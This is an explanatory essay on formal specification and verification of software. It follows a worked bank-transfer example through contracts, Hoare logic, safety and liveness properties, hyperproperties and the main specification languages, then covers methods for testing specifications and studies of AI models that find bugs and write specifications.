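# Requiring formal specification and assertion of important properties in complex software: methods and feasibility

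## What specifications, assertions and proofs are

A formal specification states what a program must or must not do, in a language where each sentence has one exact meaning. It consists of properties, which are statements about the program's behaviour that are either true or false. An assertion is a condition that a programmer writes at a particular point in the code. The computer can check it whenever execution reaches that point, or a proof can establish it in advance. Formal verification means giving a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every input it could receive. Together, these techniques are called formal methods. Galois' *Formal Methods*, an introduction by a company that sells such work, recommends full verification only for the parts of a system where failure would be most serious. In an airliner, that means fully verifying the flight controls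 and using lighter methods for the entertainment system.

Exact meaning matters because ordinary sentences can often be read in more than one way. *The Use of Formal Methods*, a chapter on safety-critical software, gives the example of the requirement that "the door shall not be shut after the horse has bolted". It is unclear which door this means if the stable has two, and whether the horse has bolted when it starts to run or only once it is at full speed. Diagrams can be just as ambiguous. Two engineers may work from the same diagram in UML, a common notation for software design, and build programs that behave differently.

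### A transfer between two accounts

Take a function, `transfer(from, to, amount)`, that moves money between accounts at a bank. One account holds 100, another holds 50, and a customer moves 30 from the first to the second. Afterwards they hold 70 and 80. A programmer can test that case in a minute, but it is one case. A specification covers all of them by giving the function a contract:

```
transfer(from, to, amount)
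  requires   0 < amount  and  amount <= balance[from]
  ensures    the total of all balances is what it was before
  ensures    no balance is negative
```

The first line of the contract is a precondition, which must hold when the function starts. If it does, the other two lines, the postconditions, must hold when the function ends. If a caller breaks the precondition, by trying to move 200 out of an account with 100 in it, the contract guarantees nothing about the result. "No balance is negative" is also an invariant, a property that should hold before and after every operation the bank performs, and `transfer` relies on it already holding for the accounts it does not touch.

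Here is a natural way to write the code:

```
a := balance[from]
b := balance[to]
balance[from] := a - amount
balance[to]   := b + amount
```

With the numbers above, `a` is 100 and `b` is 50, so the function writes 70 and 80, and the test passes. Now suppose a customer transfers 30 from the first account to itself. The precondition holds, and both reads return 100. The third line writes 70, and the fourth overwrites it with 130. The customer has gained 30 and the total has changed, so the code violates its contract.

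In September 2020 an attacker used this mistake to take about $8 million in cryptocurrency from bZx, a finance platform built on smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain, where nobody can change the code after release). Two security firms had spent 19 person-weeks auditing the platform without finding the mistake, according to Milo (2020), in *Preventing an $8M attack on Ethereum's bZx deFI platform with property-based testing*. Swapping the second and third lines fixes it, because the second read then returns 70 and the last line restores 100.

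Milo, Nielsen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding smart contract vulnerabilities with ConCert's property-based testing framework*, rebuilt the faulty code and specified that the sum of all balances stays the same, except when a call creates or destroys tokens. A tool that generates random calls then produced a self-transfer as a counterexample. A test that a self-transfer leaves the balance unchanged would also have caught the bug, but only someone who already suspected self-transfers would think of writing it. Almost anybody would write down the property about the sum for a currency, and it does not mention self-transfers. They knew about the bug before they started, however, so this is weaker evidence than finding a new one.

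### Hoare triples

The usual notation for a contract comes from the computer scientist Tony Hoare. A Hoare triple, `{P} C {Q}`, means that if the condition P is true before the code C starts, and C finishes, then the condition Q is true afterwards. Hoare first wrote it as `P{Q}R`, where Q is the code, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). Programmers later moved the braces from the code to the conditions so that they could place further assertions between the lines of a program (Apt and Olderog, 2019, *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*).

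Hoare supplied a rule for each kind of statement. For an assignment, whatever is to be true of the variable afterwards must be true of the new value beforehand: to have `x <= 10` after `x := x + 1`, one needs `x + 1 <= 10` before it. For two statements in a row, the postcondition of the first must serve as the precondition of the second. Loops are harder, because nobody can say in advance how many times they will turn. Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, on whole numbers from zero up:

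```
r := x;  q := 0
while y <= r do
    r := r - y;  q := q + 1
```

The proof uses a loop invariant, `x = r + y*q`. When x is 17 and y is 5, the pair (r, q) takes the values (17, 0), (12, 1), (7, 2) and (2, 3), and the equation holds each time. The rule for loops is that if one pass preserves the invariant, any number of passes does. When the loop stops, the invariant still holds and r is smaller than y, so q is the quotient and r is the remainder.

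The triple covers only runs in which C finishes. If y is 0, the loop keeps subtracting 0 and never ends, yet the triple remains true because the program never reaches an end at which the postcondition could be false. Hoare stated that the notation describes a program's results provided that the program terminates. Computer scientists call this partial correctness, and they use the term total correctness when a proof also establishes termination.

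The transfer code shows a second way to go wrong. If the two accounts differ, the proof is one line of arithmetic. The function replaces a and b by a − amount and b + amount, whose sum is again a + b. Someone who treats `balance[from]` and `balance[to]` as separate variables will accept this proof and wrongly conclude that the code is correct. When the accounts are the same, both expressions refer to the same memory location. Hoare's assignment rule applies only to simple variables, and he listed arrays, such as `balance`, among the things he had not covered. Apt and Olderog count arrays among the features that distinguish reasoning about programs from ordinary logic. A proof that treats arrays correctly cannot be completed until someone either adds "the accounts differ" to the precondition or reorders the lines.

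This kind of reasoning is nearly as old as computers. In *Checking a large routine*, a talk at the inauguration of Cambridge's EDSAC machine, Turing (1949) proposed that the programmer supply assertions which a second person could check one by one. He compared this to checking a long addition, in a passage that Leroy (2021) reproduces in *How can we reason about software?*. A checker who has only the answer must redo the whole sum at once because of the carries, but one who also has the total of each column can check the columns separately. Turing's example computed factorials by addition alone, and Filliâtre, in *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*, gives it a contract and loop invariants for a modern proof tool. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, attached a proposition to every connection in a program's flowchart and gave rules for checking that the propositions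 fit together. Two years later Hoare adapted the method to program text. In the 1980s Bertrand Meyer built preconditions, postconditions and invariants into a programming language, Eiffel, under the name "design by contract". By then assertions were entering ordinary practice. Hoare (2009) recalls in *Retrospective* that when he joined Microsoft's research laboratory in 1999, he was surprised to find developers putting assertions throughout their programs.

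### Safety and liveness

A safety property means that something bad never happens, such as a balance going below zero. A liveness property means that something good eventually happens, such as the bank completing or refusing every transfer. Leslie Lamport drew the distinction in 1977, and *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave it the definitions now in use. The paper treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops repeats its last state forever) and a property as a set of such sequences.

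- P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that lies in P.

Someone checking a requirement can tell from a finite log that a balance went negative, but not that the bank will never complete a transfer, because it might still do so later. Requiring the bank to complete the transfer within five seconds makes the requirement a safety property, so a violation can be found in a log.

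Safety and liveness properties are also proved differently. To prove a safety property, one finds an invariant and shows that every step preserves it. To prove a liveness property, one typically finds a quantity that every step reduces and that cannot decrease forever, as Turing had already done to show that his routine stops. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property, in their sense, is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A familiar example is total correctness, which combines partial correctness, a safety property, with termination, a liveness property.

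### What a checking tool can and cannot decide

Meyer, in *Soundness and Completeness*, calls a program analysis sound if it reports all errors and complete if it reports only real errors. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a tool can be sound by rejecting every program or complete by accepting every program. Meyer thinks soundness is more important because a missed error usually does more damage than a false alarm, but he adds that programmers soon give up on a tool that raises too many false alarms.

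The word "sound" can be misleading in a product description. Smaragdakis (2016) points out that people who analyse programs by running them typically call a tool "sound" if it warns only of true bugs, which is what Meyer calls "complete". Smaragdakis also warns that analyses that are sound for a simplified version of a programming language are typically not sound for the full language.

No tool can be sound and complete for all programs and always give an answer. This follows from Turing's proof that the halting problem is undecidable. If a checker could always tell whether a given program eventually stops, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own text, then loops forever if the verdict is "stops" and stops if the verdict is "loops". The verdict is wrong either way, so no such checker exists. The same limit applies to detecting whether a program ever produces a negative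 bank balance. If we take any program that leaves the accounts alone and add a last line that sets a balance to −1, the new program produces a negative balance exactly when the original stops. A perfect detector of negative balances would therefore solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem extends the argument to every property of what programs compute, except those that hold for all programs or for none.

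The theorem rules out a single tool that is right about every program, but a tool can still be right about the program at hand, so automatic verification is not hopeless, as people sometimes conclude. Meyer notes that analysers now settle termination for very large classes of programs. Some tools restrict the programs they accept, for instance to those whose loops have a fixed limit (`transfer` has no loops at all). Others need hints from a person, such as the invariant in Hoare's division. Many can return "unknown". When three researchers described termination provers of this sort in 2011, an editorial in Communications of the ACM explained that they were not claiming to have solved the halting problem. An "unknown" is not evidence of a bug, but whoever signs off the software must treat the property as unproved.

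### Four ways of checking, from weakest to strongest

The contract for `transfer` can serve every method below, so the effort of writing it is not tied to any one of them.

| Method | What it examines | What happens with the self-transfer bug |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime assertion | The runs that actually occur | The check fails the first time somebody makes a self-transfer |
| Generated tests | Many runs on random or semi-random inputs | Found, if the generator ever picks the same account twice |
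| Bounded search | Every run up to a chosen size, say three accounts and balances up to 100 | Found |
| Proof | Every run that meets the precondition | No valid proof exists until someone changes the code or the contract |

Galois compares the last row with geometry, where people establish Pythagoras's theorem by proof rather than by measuring triangles. The comparison is fair, but a theorem about a program also depends on the machine that runs it. Hoare made his proofs conditional on the language behaving as his axioms describe, and he gave integer overflow as an example. On some computers, adding 1 to the largest number the machine can store gives 0. On such a machine, the last line of `transfer` could turn a very large balance into a very small one, and a proof that used ordinary whole-number arithmetic would still succeed.

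## Choosing which properties to state

The faulty `transfer` never crashes. If a bank had required only that its software not crash, the software could be proved to meet that requirement and still let a customer gain 30 by paying themselves. A proof's value therefore depends on which properties people chose to require. *Specification Engineering* (Chechik, Kang and colleagues, 2025), the report of a week-long seminar, notes a wealth of research on tools that take specifications as input, but much less on how to come up with the specifications.

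### From a loss to a constraint

Safety engineers start from what must not happen and work back to its causes, which they call hazard analysis. One widely used method is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. It has four steps, here applied to the bank:

1. Name the loss and the condition that leads to it. The loss is that the bank owes customers money nobody paid in. The condition is that the total of all balances rises without a deposit. Turned round, this gives the first constraint: no transfer may change the total.
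2. Draw who controls what. The customer's phone sends commands to the ledger, and the ledger sends back replies.
3. For each command, ask when it would do harm: if it is missing, if it comes when it should not, if it comes too early, too late or out of order, or if it stops too soon or goes on too long.
4. Work out how each harmful case could come about.

In step 3, the analyst may notice a second loss, a customer who pays twice. In step 4, the analyst traces this to the phone, which loses its connection before the reply arrives and sends the command again. The contract for `transfer` allows this because each call preserves the total and keeps every balance above zero. The first call leaves 70 and 80, and the second leaves 40 and 110. The bank therefore also needs a constraint that it carries out each request at most once.

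A fault tree starts from one event and branches into possible causes. An OR gate joins causes that are each enough alone, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together. If the event is "money is created", one branch might be two overlapping transfers. When an account holding 100 pays 30 to each of two others at the same moment, both calls can read 100 and write 70, so the receivers gain 60 but the payer loses only 30. To prevent this, no other transfer may touch either account between a transfer's first read and its last write. Another branch might need two failures, such as an employee who alters a balance by hand and a supervisor who approves the change without looking. Causes that are enough alone usually deserve a formal property first.

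Threat modelling assumes that somebody is trying to bring the loss about. The analyst lists the assets (the balances), the entry points (a web request for a transfer) and the trust boundaries, where data from outsiders reaches code that the bank relies on. The next step is to ask what an attacker could send across each boundary. An attacker could name someone else's account as `from`, or set `amount` to −30, which would pull money out of the "receiving" account. The negative amount breaks the precondition, so the contract does not cover it. Preconditions are useful between pieces of code that cooperate, but at a trust boundary the requirement has to cover every request:

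```
handle(request)
  requires   nothing
  ensures    the total of all balances is what it was before
  ensures    no balance is negative
  ensures    a balance falls only if the account's owner sent the request
  ensures    a request that the bank has already carried out changes nothing
```

AI models can draft a threat model. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* recommends giving the AI what a new security engineer would get on the first day, including architecture documents, the history of changes and past vulnerabilities. When the threat model was well defined, 90 percent of the AI's findings were exploitable, but this figure comes from one team and is reported by Anthropic, which sells the AI.

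### Kinds of property and their cost

Some properties apply to every program, such as never reading memory that does not belong to it. Hellerstein (2026), in *No Room for Bugs*, calls these universal properties and contrasts them with "arbitrary" ones that belong to a particular program, such as the rule that every voter can vote only once. More common names are generic and bespoke. A generic property takes almost no effort to state, because a toolmaker writes it once for everybody. But generic properties miss many bugs, since most bugs in most programs do not show up as crashes, according to lecture slides from the New Jersey Institute of Technology.

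| Kind of property | Example for the bank | Where the cost lies |
|---|---|---|
| No crash or memory error | The code never reads outside the `balance` array | Very little to write. Some languages exclude most memory errors when they compile the program |
| Authorization | Only the owner can move money out of an account | Low for one rule, higher when many rules interact |
| Functional correctness | The receiving balance rises by exactly `amount` | Someone must define the right result for every input |
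| Protocol agreement | Two data centres never record different transfers under the same number | A model of lost messages, delays and crashes |
| Liveness | The bank completes or refuses every transfer | Assumptions about the network and the scheduler, and an argument that progress never stops |
| Timing | The reply comes within five seconds | A model of the hardware as well as the code |

The effort that authorization properties require depends on the number of rules, because rules that look harmless separately can contradict each other. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026), a survey of machine-checked security proofs, describes a verified algorithm that researchers used to find conflicts in firewall policies with several hundred thousand rules.

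Functional correctness can sometimes be stated briefly. In *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, Wayne (2019) defines a sorted list in one line: for any positions i and j, if i < j, then the item at i is at most the item at j. But a definition of correctness for a tax calculation or a video decoder may be as long as the program. An alternative is to write a second version that is slow and simple, and to require that both give the same answers. In *Finding Bugs*, matklad (2026) calls this by far the most important technique for testing algorithms, and argues that designers of reliable systems have a duty to provide something to compare against.

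Ordinary tests are weakest at checking agreement between machines, because the bugs depend on the order in which messages arrive. Engineers can describe how the machines coordinate in TLA+, a specification language for concurrent systems, but *An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant* (2026) observes that almost nobody writes such a specification for their service, and fewer keep one up to date. Its author built a tool that uses an AI model to write the specification from the code. On etcd, a database that stores shared settings for clusters of computers, the tool produced a counterexample that matched a bug report still open at the time.

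For timing and memory use, a stricter rule can be easier to check than the exact one. Barthe mentions a verified checker for JavaCard, a version of Java for smart cards, which establishes that a program never allocates memory inside a loop. Such a program runs in bounded memory, and nobody has to calculate how much each loop uses. However, the checker also rejects some harmless programs.

### Properties that compare two runs

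Suppose the bank caps every balance at 1,000 and refuses any payment that would take the receiver over the cap. If a customer sends 400, the bank accepts the payment when the receiver holds 500 and refuses it when the receiver holds 700. The customer can therefore work out a stranger's balance by trying different amounts. No log of a single run shows an error, because a refusal is sometimes the correct reply. The leak is visible only by comparing two runs that differ only in the receiver's balance.

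Noninterference means that what users with secret access do has no effect on what users without it observe. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, explain why it falls outside Alpern and Schneider's definition of a property. They model a system as the set T of its possible executions. An ordinary property P is also a set of executions, and the system has it if T ⊆ P, so one can judge each execution separately. Noninterference requires that, for every execution t in T, T also contains an execution with t's secret inputs removed and the same public events, so whether t is acceptable depends on what else is in T. Clarkson and Schneider call such a requirement a hyperproperty, a set H of sets of executions, and the system has it if T ∈ H.

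Service agreements can contain hyperproperties too. A requirement that the mean response time be under one second is an ordinary property if it applies to each execution separately, but a hyperproperty if it applies to the mean over all executions, because fast executions can then make up for a slow one. If nine of ten equally busy executions average 0.5 seconds and the other averages 3 seconds, the overall mean is 0.75 seconds, so the system meets the overall requirement but not the one for each execution.

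Engineers can check many hyperproperties with ordinary tools by using a technique called self-composition. They run two copies of the system with the same public inputs and different secrets, and treat the pair as one program. "Both copies give the sender the same reply" is then an ordinary assertion about that program. *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* extends the technique to a larger class of hyperproperties, so engineers can check them with the tools they already use for high-level designs.

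A real bank cannot fully satisfy noninterference, because a customer has to see the money that another customer sends. The requirement must therefore list the permitted information flows, and the proof then rules out all others. Barthe reports that the team behind seL4, a small operating-system kernel, proved a version of noninterference that allows information through specified channels.

A proof about a design also may not carry over to the code. Programmers usually develop code by narrowing a design, so that the code's executions are a subset of those the design allows. An ordinary property survives this, because if every execution of the design satisfies it, so does every execution of the code. Clarkson and Schneider give an example where secrecy does not survive. A design outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, chosen unpredictably, so the possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is.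 A program that always outputs the secret bit is a legitimate narrowing of that design, but it reveals the secret. Compilers raise the same problem. Barthe notes that the usual definition of a correct compiler does not guarantee that security properties survive compilation.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

Most bespoke properties exist only in programmers' heads or implicitly in the code. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) uses the term logic bug for behaviour that conflicts with such an implicit rule, and compares four ways of finding logic bugs with AI. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, gives the details. The researchers collected 21 known bugs, nine in the database SQLite and the rest in image and compression software. For each bug, they gave the model Claude Mythos 5 the code from before the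 repair and let it submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, with three runs per method. A bug counted as found if an input produced different results in the old and repaired versions. In "blind" trials, the model had to infer the broken rule from the code, while in "informed" trials the researchers supplied it.

| Method | Blind | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
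| Symbolic execution, which runs code on unknowns and solves for inputs | 0 | 13 by reading the code, 2 of them confirmed by the engine |
| Fuzzing with AI help | 0 | 1 |

The simplest methods did best, and the researchers credit the models' ability to infer from source code what a program is meant to do. The scores fit that explanation. Fuzzing and symbolic execution search for inputs and need a rule to check each result against. Without one, they can detect a crash but not a wrong answer. Supplying the rule was not enough to make the search tools effective, though. In the symbolic execution trials, the model found 13 bugs by reading the code, and the engine could confirm only two.

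The jump from 11 to 20 suggests that a missing rule accounted for most of the failures in code review. The jump probably overstates the benefit of a written specification, because the researchers supplied the exact rule that the code broke. A specification written in advance would contain many rules, most of which the code obeyed, and would not point to the bug.

Newer models infer rules better. In blind code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. In a separate search, the researchers found previously unknown bugs in macOS, the security component Caliptra, the Rust compiler and the part of Linux that checks small programs before they run inside the kernel. Other software relies on the last two to check its generic properties.

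An inferred rule is still a guess about what somebody intended. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had an AI agent read the names, comments and documentation in more than 100 Python packages, propose properties and test them. The agent produced 984 bug reports. The team reviewed 50 of them by hand and found that 56% described real bugs and 32% described real bugs worth reporting. For example, the agent proposed that a function sampling from the Wald distribution, which has only positive values, should never return a negative number. The function sometimes did, and NumPy's maintainers accepted a fix. The agent also assumed that a date library should always place Easter on a Sunday. The library returned other weekdays for some years in the Julian calendar, and its maintainers replied that this was intended. Maaz and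 colleagues conclude that when code rests on an unstated assumption, only its maintainers can decide which property is correct.

### Systems without an agreed specification

A sceptic can go further and say that most large systems have no specification to verify, and that nobody could now agree on one. Even specialists disagree about what counts as a specification. Chechik and colleagues report that some participants at their seminar reserved the word for descriptions of expected behaviour, while others would apply it to almost any software artefact, including code. Agreement is even harder once a system has many users, because somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whatever the documentation promises. Programmers call this Hyrum's law. If a function happens to return accounts in alphabetical order, someone will write a program that needs them in that order. A specification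 written years later must then either require alphabetical order, which was never intended, or allow changes that would break the program.

This is a strong objection to specifying everything, but few people need to do that. Wayne distinguishes full verification from partial verification, which covers only some of the requirements. One could prove that a login system never crashes or accepts a wrong password, without proving that it locks an account after three failures. Wayne adds that even when developers do not know exactly what a customer wants, they can assume that the customer does not want crashes or security holes. The contract for `transfer` is also partial. A function that did nothing would satisfy it, but it still catches the self-transfer. The contract does not mention the order of accounts in a list, so it does not affect people who rely on that order.

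Existing tests often contain partial properties. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes turning existing tests into theorems about 123 open-source libraries. When a specification must leave a behavior open, developers can discourage people from relying on a particular outcome. The designers of the programming language Go left the order in which a program visits a table's entries unspecified, and made it vary from run to run so that nobody could depend on it.

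The size of the possible loss is a better guide to which properties to require than the number of complaints. After filing more than 500 bug reports in a month, Keles (2026) wondered in *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?* whether cases that billions of people had never hit were important. For a drawing program, many of them may not be. But where an attacker can choose the input, a violation can matter even if ordinary users rarely trigger it. Few customers have any reason to pay themselves, for example, but the attacker at bZx did.

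## Writing a specification and testing whether it says what was meant

Once a team has chosen its properties, it has to write them in a language that a tool can read. The main families of specification language differ in which properties they make easy to state.

| Family | What a statement describes | What is awkward to state |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts in code: ACSL for C, JML for Java, Verus for Rust, and Dafny, a programming language with contracts built in | The program's data before and after one call of a function | The order of events across many calls or machines |
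| State machines: TLA+, Alloy | A system's variables and the steps that may change them | Details of the code, such as pointers and integer overflow |
| Temporal logic: LTL, CTL | The order of events over a whole run | Calculations, such as the sum of a million balances |
| Proof assistants: Rocq, Lean, Isabelle | Almost any mathematical statement | Very little, but somebody has to supply most of the proof |

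Here is the requirement that `transfer` leave the total unchanged, written in Dafny:

```
method Transfer(balance: array<int>, from: nat, to: nat, amount: int)
  requires from < balance.Length && to < balance.Length
  requires 0 < amount <= balance[from]
  modifies balance
  ensures  Sum(balance[..]) == old(Sum(balance[..]))
```

`old` gives the value from before the call, and the author has to define `Sum`. The first precondition is new. The contract in plain words left implicit that both accounts exist, but Dafny rejects `balance[from]` unless the contract guarantees that the account exists.

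In TLA+, the same requirement for two accounts that start with 100 and 50 could be:

```
TotalConserved == [](Total(balance) = 150)
```

The symbol `[]` means "always", so the total must be 150 in every state the bank can reach, even while several transfers overlap. If the model withdraws the money in one step and deposits it in the next, the balances after the first step are 70 and 50, and the property fails. The author must then decide whether anyone could observe the bank in that state and, if so, add a variable for money in transit. This question does not arise in Dafny, because the contract compares only the state at the start and end of a call.

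Temporal logic suits requirements such as "every request eventually gets a reply", which is written `G (request -> F reply)`, where G means "always" and F means "eventually". Such formulas are short but hard to read and write correctly, according to the seminar report by Chechik and colleagues. Ready-made patterns exist for common properties, but very little research has tested whether they help.

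The choice of specification language often depends on the language the program is written in. *LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses ACSL to test AI models on C programs because ACSL can describe memory safety in C and works with existing C tools. The paper also cites evidence that models write ACSL better than Rocq or Lean.

### How a specification goes wrong

A specification for a sorting function has to require that the output be sorted and that each value occur as often in the output as in the input. If it required only sorted output, a function that always returns an empty list would satisfy it, because an empty list is sorted. If it also required the output to contain the same values as the input, but not the same number of each, a function could still turn 3, 3, 1 into 1, 3.

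AI models leave similar gaps. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test of how well they write Verus specifications, includes a problem about pairs of numbers with no common factor. GPT-5.3-Codex required only that the two numbers not both be even, which allows 3 and 6. *Verus-SpecGym* warns that a tool could verify incorrect code against such a weak postcondition. On another problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake and wrote a condition so complicated that it excluded correct answers.

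A contradictory precondition is worse than a weak postcondition. Suppose one engineer requires `0 < amount`, and a colleague who writes outgoing payments as negative numbers adds `amount < 0`. A proof about `transfer` only has to cover calls that satisfy the precondition. No number meets both conditions, so the verifier accepts any code and any postcondition, even "the total doubles". It will report an error at calls from code that the team also verifies, because no caller can meet the precondition, but it will report nothing if all the calls come from outside that code.

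Temporal formulas can be true for the same empty reason. "Every request eventually gets a reply" is true of a system that never receives a request. Specialists call such a result vacuous.

### Testing the specification

Some checks are automatic and take little effort, so it makes sense to run them before asking people to spend time on a specification. The first can be using an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, to find an input that meets the precondition. For `transfer`, a balance of 100 and an amount of 30 meet it. With the colleague's extra line, the solver would report that no such input exists.

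*LASA* (2025), a paper on hardware security, restates a standard vacuity test for temporal formulas. The test replaces part of the formula first with "true" and then with "false". If the verdict is the same both times, that part has no effect on the result. For example, a system that never receives requests satisfies `G (request -> F reply)` vacuously. With "true" in place of `F reply`, the formula holds trivially. With "false", it means that no request ever arrives, which is also true of this system. Testing every part takes roughly as much work as checking the whole formula once per part. Tools can do most of this automatically, but *Bounded Loops* (2026) notes that nothing equivalent exists for the commands and test suites that AI coding agents usually have to pass.

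Silva, Martins and Mendes (2026), in *ProofPulse*, offer a related check for Dafny. Their tool traces which parts of a program and its contract a proof depends on, and flags unnecessary preconditions and vacuous proofs. On 252 programs, its best version raised no false alarms about preconditions. But the tool cannot check whether the contract matches what its author intended.

That takes examples. The original contract for `transfer` requires only that the total stay the same and that no balance be negative. Starting from 100 and 50, a transfer of 30 should give 70 and 80, and the contract allows this. It rules out 70 and 50, because 30 has vanished. But it also allows 130 and 20, where the payer has taken 30 from the receiver. The obvious repair is to state both new balances:

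```
ensures  balance[from] = old(balance[from]) - amount
ensures  balance[to]   = old(balance[to]) + amount
```

After a repair, the automatic checks need to run again. If the solver now looks for an allowed input with no acceptable output, it finds the self-transfer, where an account holding 100 would have to end with both 70 and 130. The two lines should apply only when the accounts differ, and the contract needs two more lines stating that a self-transfer changes nothing and that every other account keeps its balance.

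Dafny can check examples like these without running the program. When a test calls a function, Dafny uses the function's contract and ignores its code, so a failed test can expose a weak contract even if the code is correct. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) describes a search function that should return the position of a value, or −1 if the value is missing. One AI-written contract also allowed results below −1, and every test failed. Another required the first position, although the description allowed any position where the value occurs. To catch that, the researchers wrote a test that should fail, asserting that a search for 3 in the list 3, 2, 1, 3 returns position 0. Dafny proved the assertion, which showed that the contract was too strict.

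Mutation testing finds gaps in a specification that nobody has thought to check with an example. A tool makes a small change to a program that meets its specification, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and runs the verifier again. If the changed program, called a mutant, still passes, the specification may be too weak. For example, `transfer` still meets its original contract after all four of its lines are deleted, which reveals the gap. *MutDafny* (Amaral, 2025) presents such a tool, with 40 kinds of change, some based on bugs that developers had fixed in public Dafny projects. Amaral ran it on 794 programs, examined some of the surviving mutants by hand, and found five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code.

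A surviving mutant can be harmless. For example, in a loop that counts from 0 to n in ones, replacing `i < n` with `i != n` makes no difference. *DafnyCert* (2026) therefore looks for an input on which the mutant and the original behave differently. A specification can also be too weak even when no mutants survive. *DafnyCert* examined programs for which MutDafny had left no survivors and still found behaviour that the specifications did not constrain. It added nine kinds of mutation to expose this behaviour, including some that alter the order or content of collections.

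The author can also try to prove statements that should follow from the specification. The repaired contract implies that the total never changes and that sending the 30 back restores both accounts. The author can prove both without looking at any code, and a counterexample to either would show that the contract does not mean what the author thinks. Such checking can be a large part of the work. Pamela Zave told the seminar that 62 percent of the code in her Alloy model of network architecture is purely for validation.

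Somebody who did not write the specification should also read it, which is easier if the formulas are simple. In an experiment with 181 participants, which Shahar Maoz presented at the same seminar, removing negations and using fewer operators were among the changes that most improved comprehension. For example, "0 < amount ≤ balance" is easier to check than the equivalent "not (amount ≤ 0 or amount > balance)".

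Human review alone misses many errors in specifications. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains Lean specifications for 161 small programming problems. Each took an average of 25 minutes to write and another 15 minutes for other annotators to review. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026), AI agents later examined the specifications and found arguable errors in 80 of them. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding.

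In 48 of the 80, the author had expressed the idea incorrectly in Lean. The most common mistake, in 15 problems, was to write "P and Q" instead of "if P then Q". For example, "if the list is not empty, return its largest item" becomes "the list is not empty, and the function returns its largest item", which no function can satisfy when the list is empty. A satisfiability test would catch this. Attempts to prove code correct exposed only about half of the faulty specifications, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, proved programs correct against 34 of them.

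### Specifications written by AI models

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with a method called COINS. COINS uses HumanEval, a standard set of 164 small Python problems. One problem asks for a function that sorts the items at every third position of a list. A full specification has three parts: the items at every third position are in order, the other positions keep their items, and the output is a rearrangement of the input.

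The model under test receives the description of a problem and a correct program, and writes a specification in Rocq. The specification then goes through four stages:

1. Rocq has to accept it as well-formed.
2. A second model, the prover, must prove that the specification allows the first known correct pair of input and output.
3. The prover must do the same for all the correct pairs, of which there are about 756 per problem on average.
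4. The prover considers ten wrong outputs, which the researchers produced by mutating the correct program. If it can prove that the specification allows one of them, the specification fails.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the prover and had three attempts at each proof. The table shows how many of the 164 specifications remained after each stage.

| Model | Well-formed | First case | All correct cases | Wrong cases | Score |
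|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 128 | 100 | 46 | 46 | 28.05% |
| GPT-5 | 110 | 76 | 25 | 25 | 15.24% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98 | 74 | 24 | 24 | 14.63% |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 20 | 7 | 7 | 4.27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32 | 25 | 3 | 3 | 1.83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 1.22% |

These scores probably understate the quality of the specifications. A successful proof is conclusive because Rocq has checked it, but a failed attempt may mean either that the specification is wrong or that the prover missed a proof that exists. In the same test, Gemini proved all the correct cases for only 50 of the 164 specifications that experts had written and reviewed, and the other 114 are unlikely to all be wrong. By this measure, Gemini's 46 is close to the experts' 50.

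The wrong cases eliminated nothing. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that specifications which pass the correct cases are usually precise. But a specification that allowed every output would also pass all the correct cases, so the evidence of precision comes from the ten wrong cases per problem. For most of those, the only check was the prover's own judgment that the specification excluded the wrong output, which it did not have to prove.

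The six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones do much better on CLEVER. In that benchmark, a model reads a description, writes a specification and proves it equivalent to a hidden reference specification. It must then write a program and prove that it meets the reference. In 2025 the best systems completed one of the 161 problems. In 2026, Sosso and colleagues completed 59 with Claude Opus 4.6, 56 with GPT-5.4 and 35 with Kimi K2.5, using better tools and longer time limits.

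Most of the remaining failures came from the benchmark. Claude produced a specification that fitted the description for 159 problems, according to the agent's own judgment, which the researchers then inspected. The hidden reference was often wrong. In 13 further cases the description had two defensible readings, typically because it did not cover unusual inputs. CLEVER also treats two specifications as equivalent if the same programs satisfy both. Any two specifications that no program can satisfy are therefore equivalent, and two of Claude's proofs succeeded for this reason.

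Faria and colleagues also got good results by giving Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 tests and the verifier's error messages. Together, the models produced annotations that verified for 98.2% of 110 Dafny programs within eight attempts. The preconditions and postconditions were logically equivalent to an expert's for 96.4% of the programs. For the other four, they were slightly too strict or too loose, and Claude corrected all four once the researchers added tests that should fail. However, the programs were short, averaging 23 lines without annotations.

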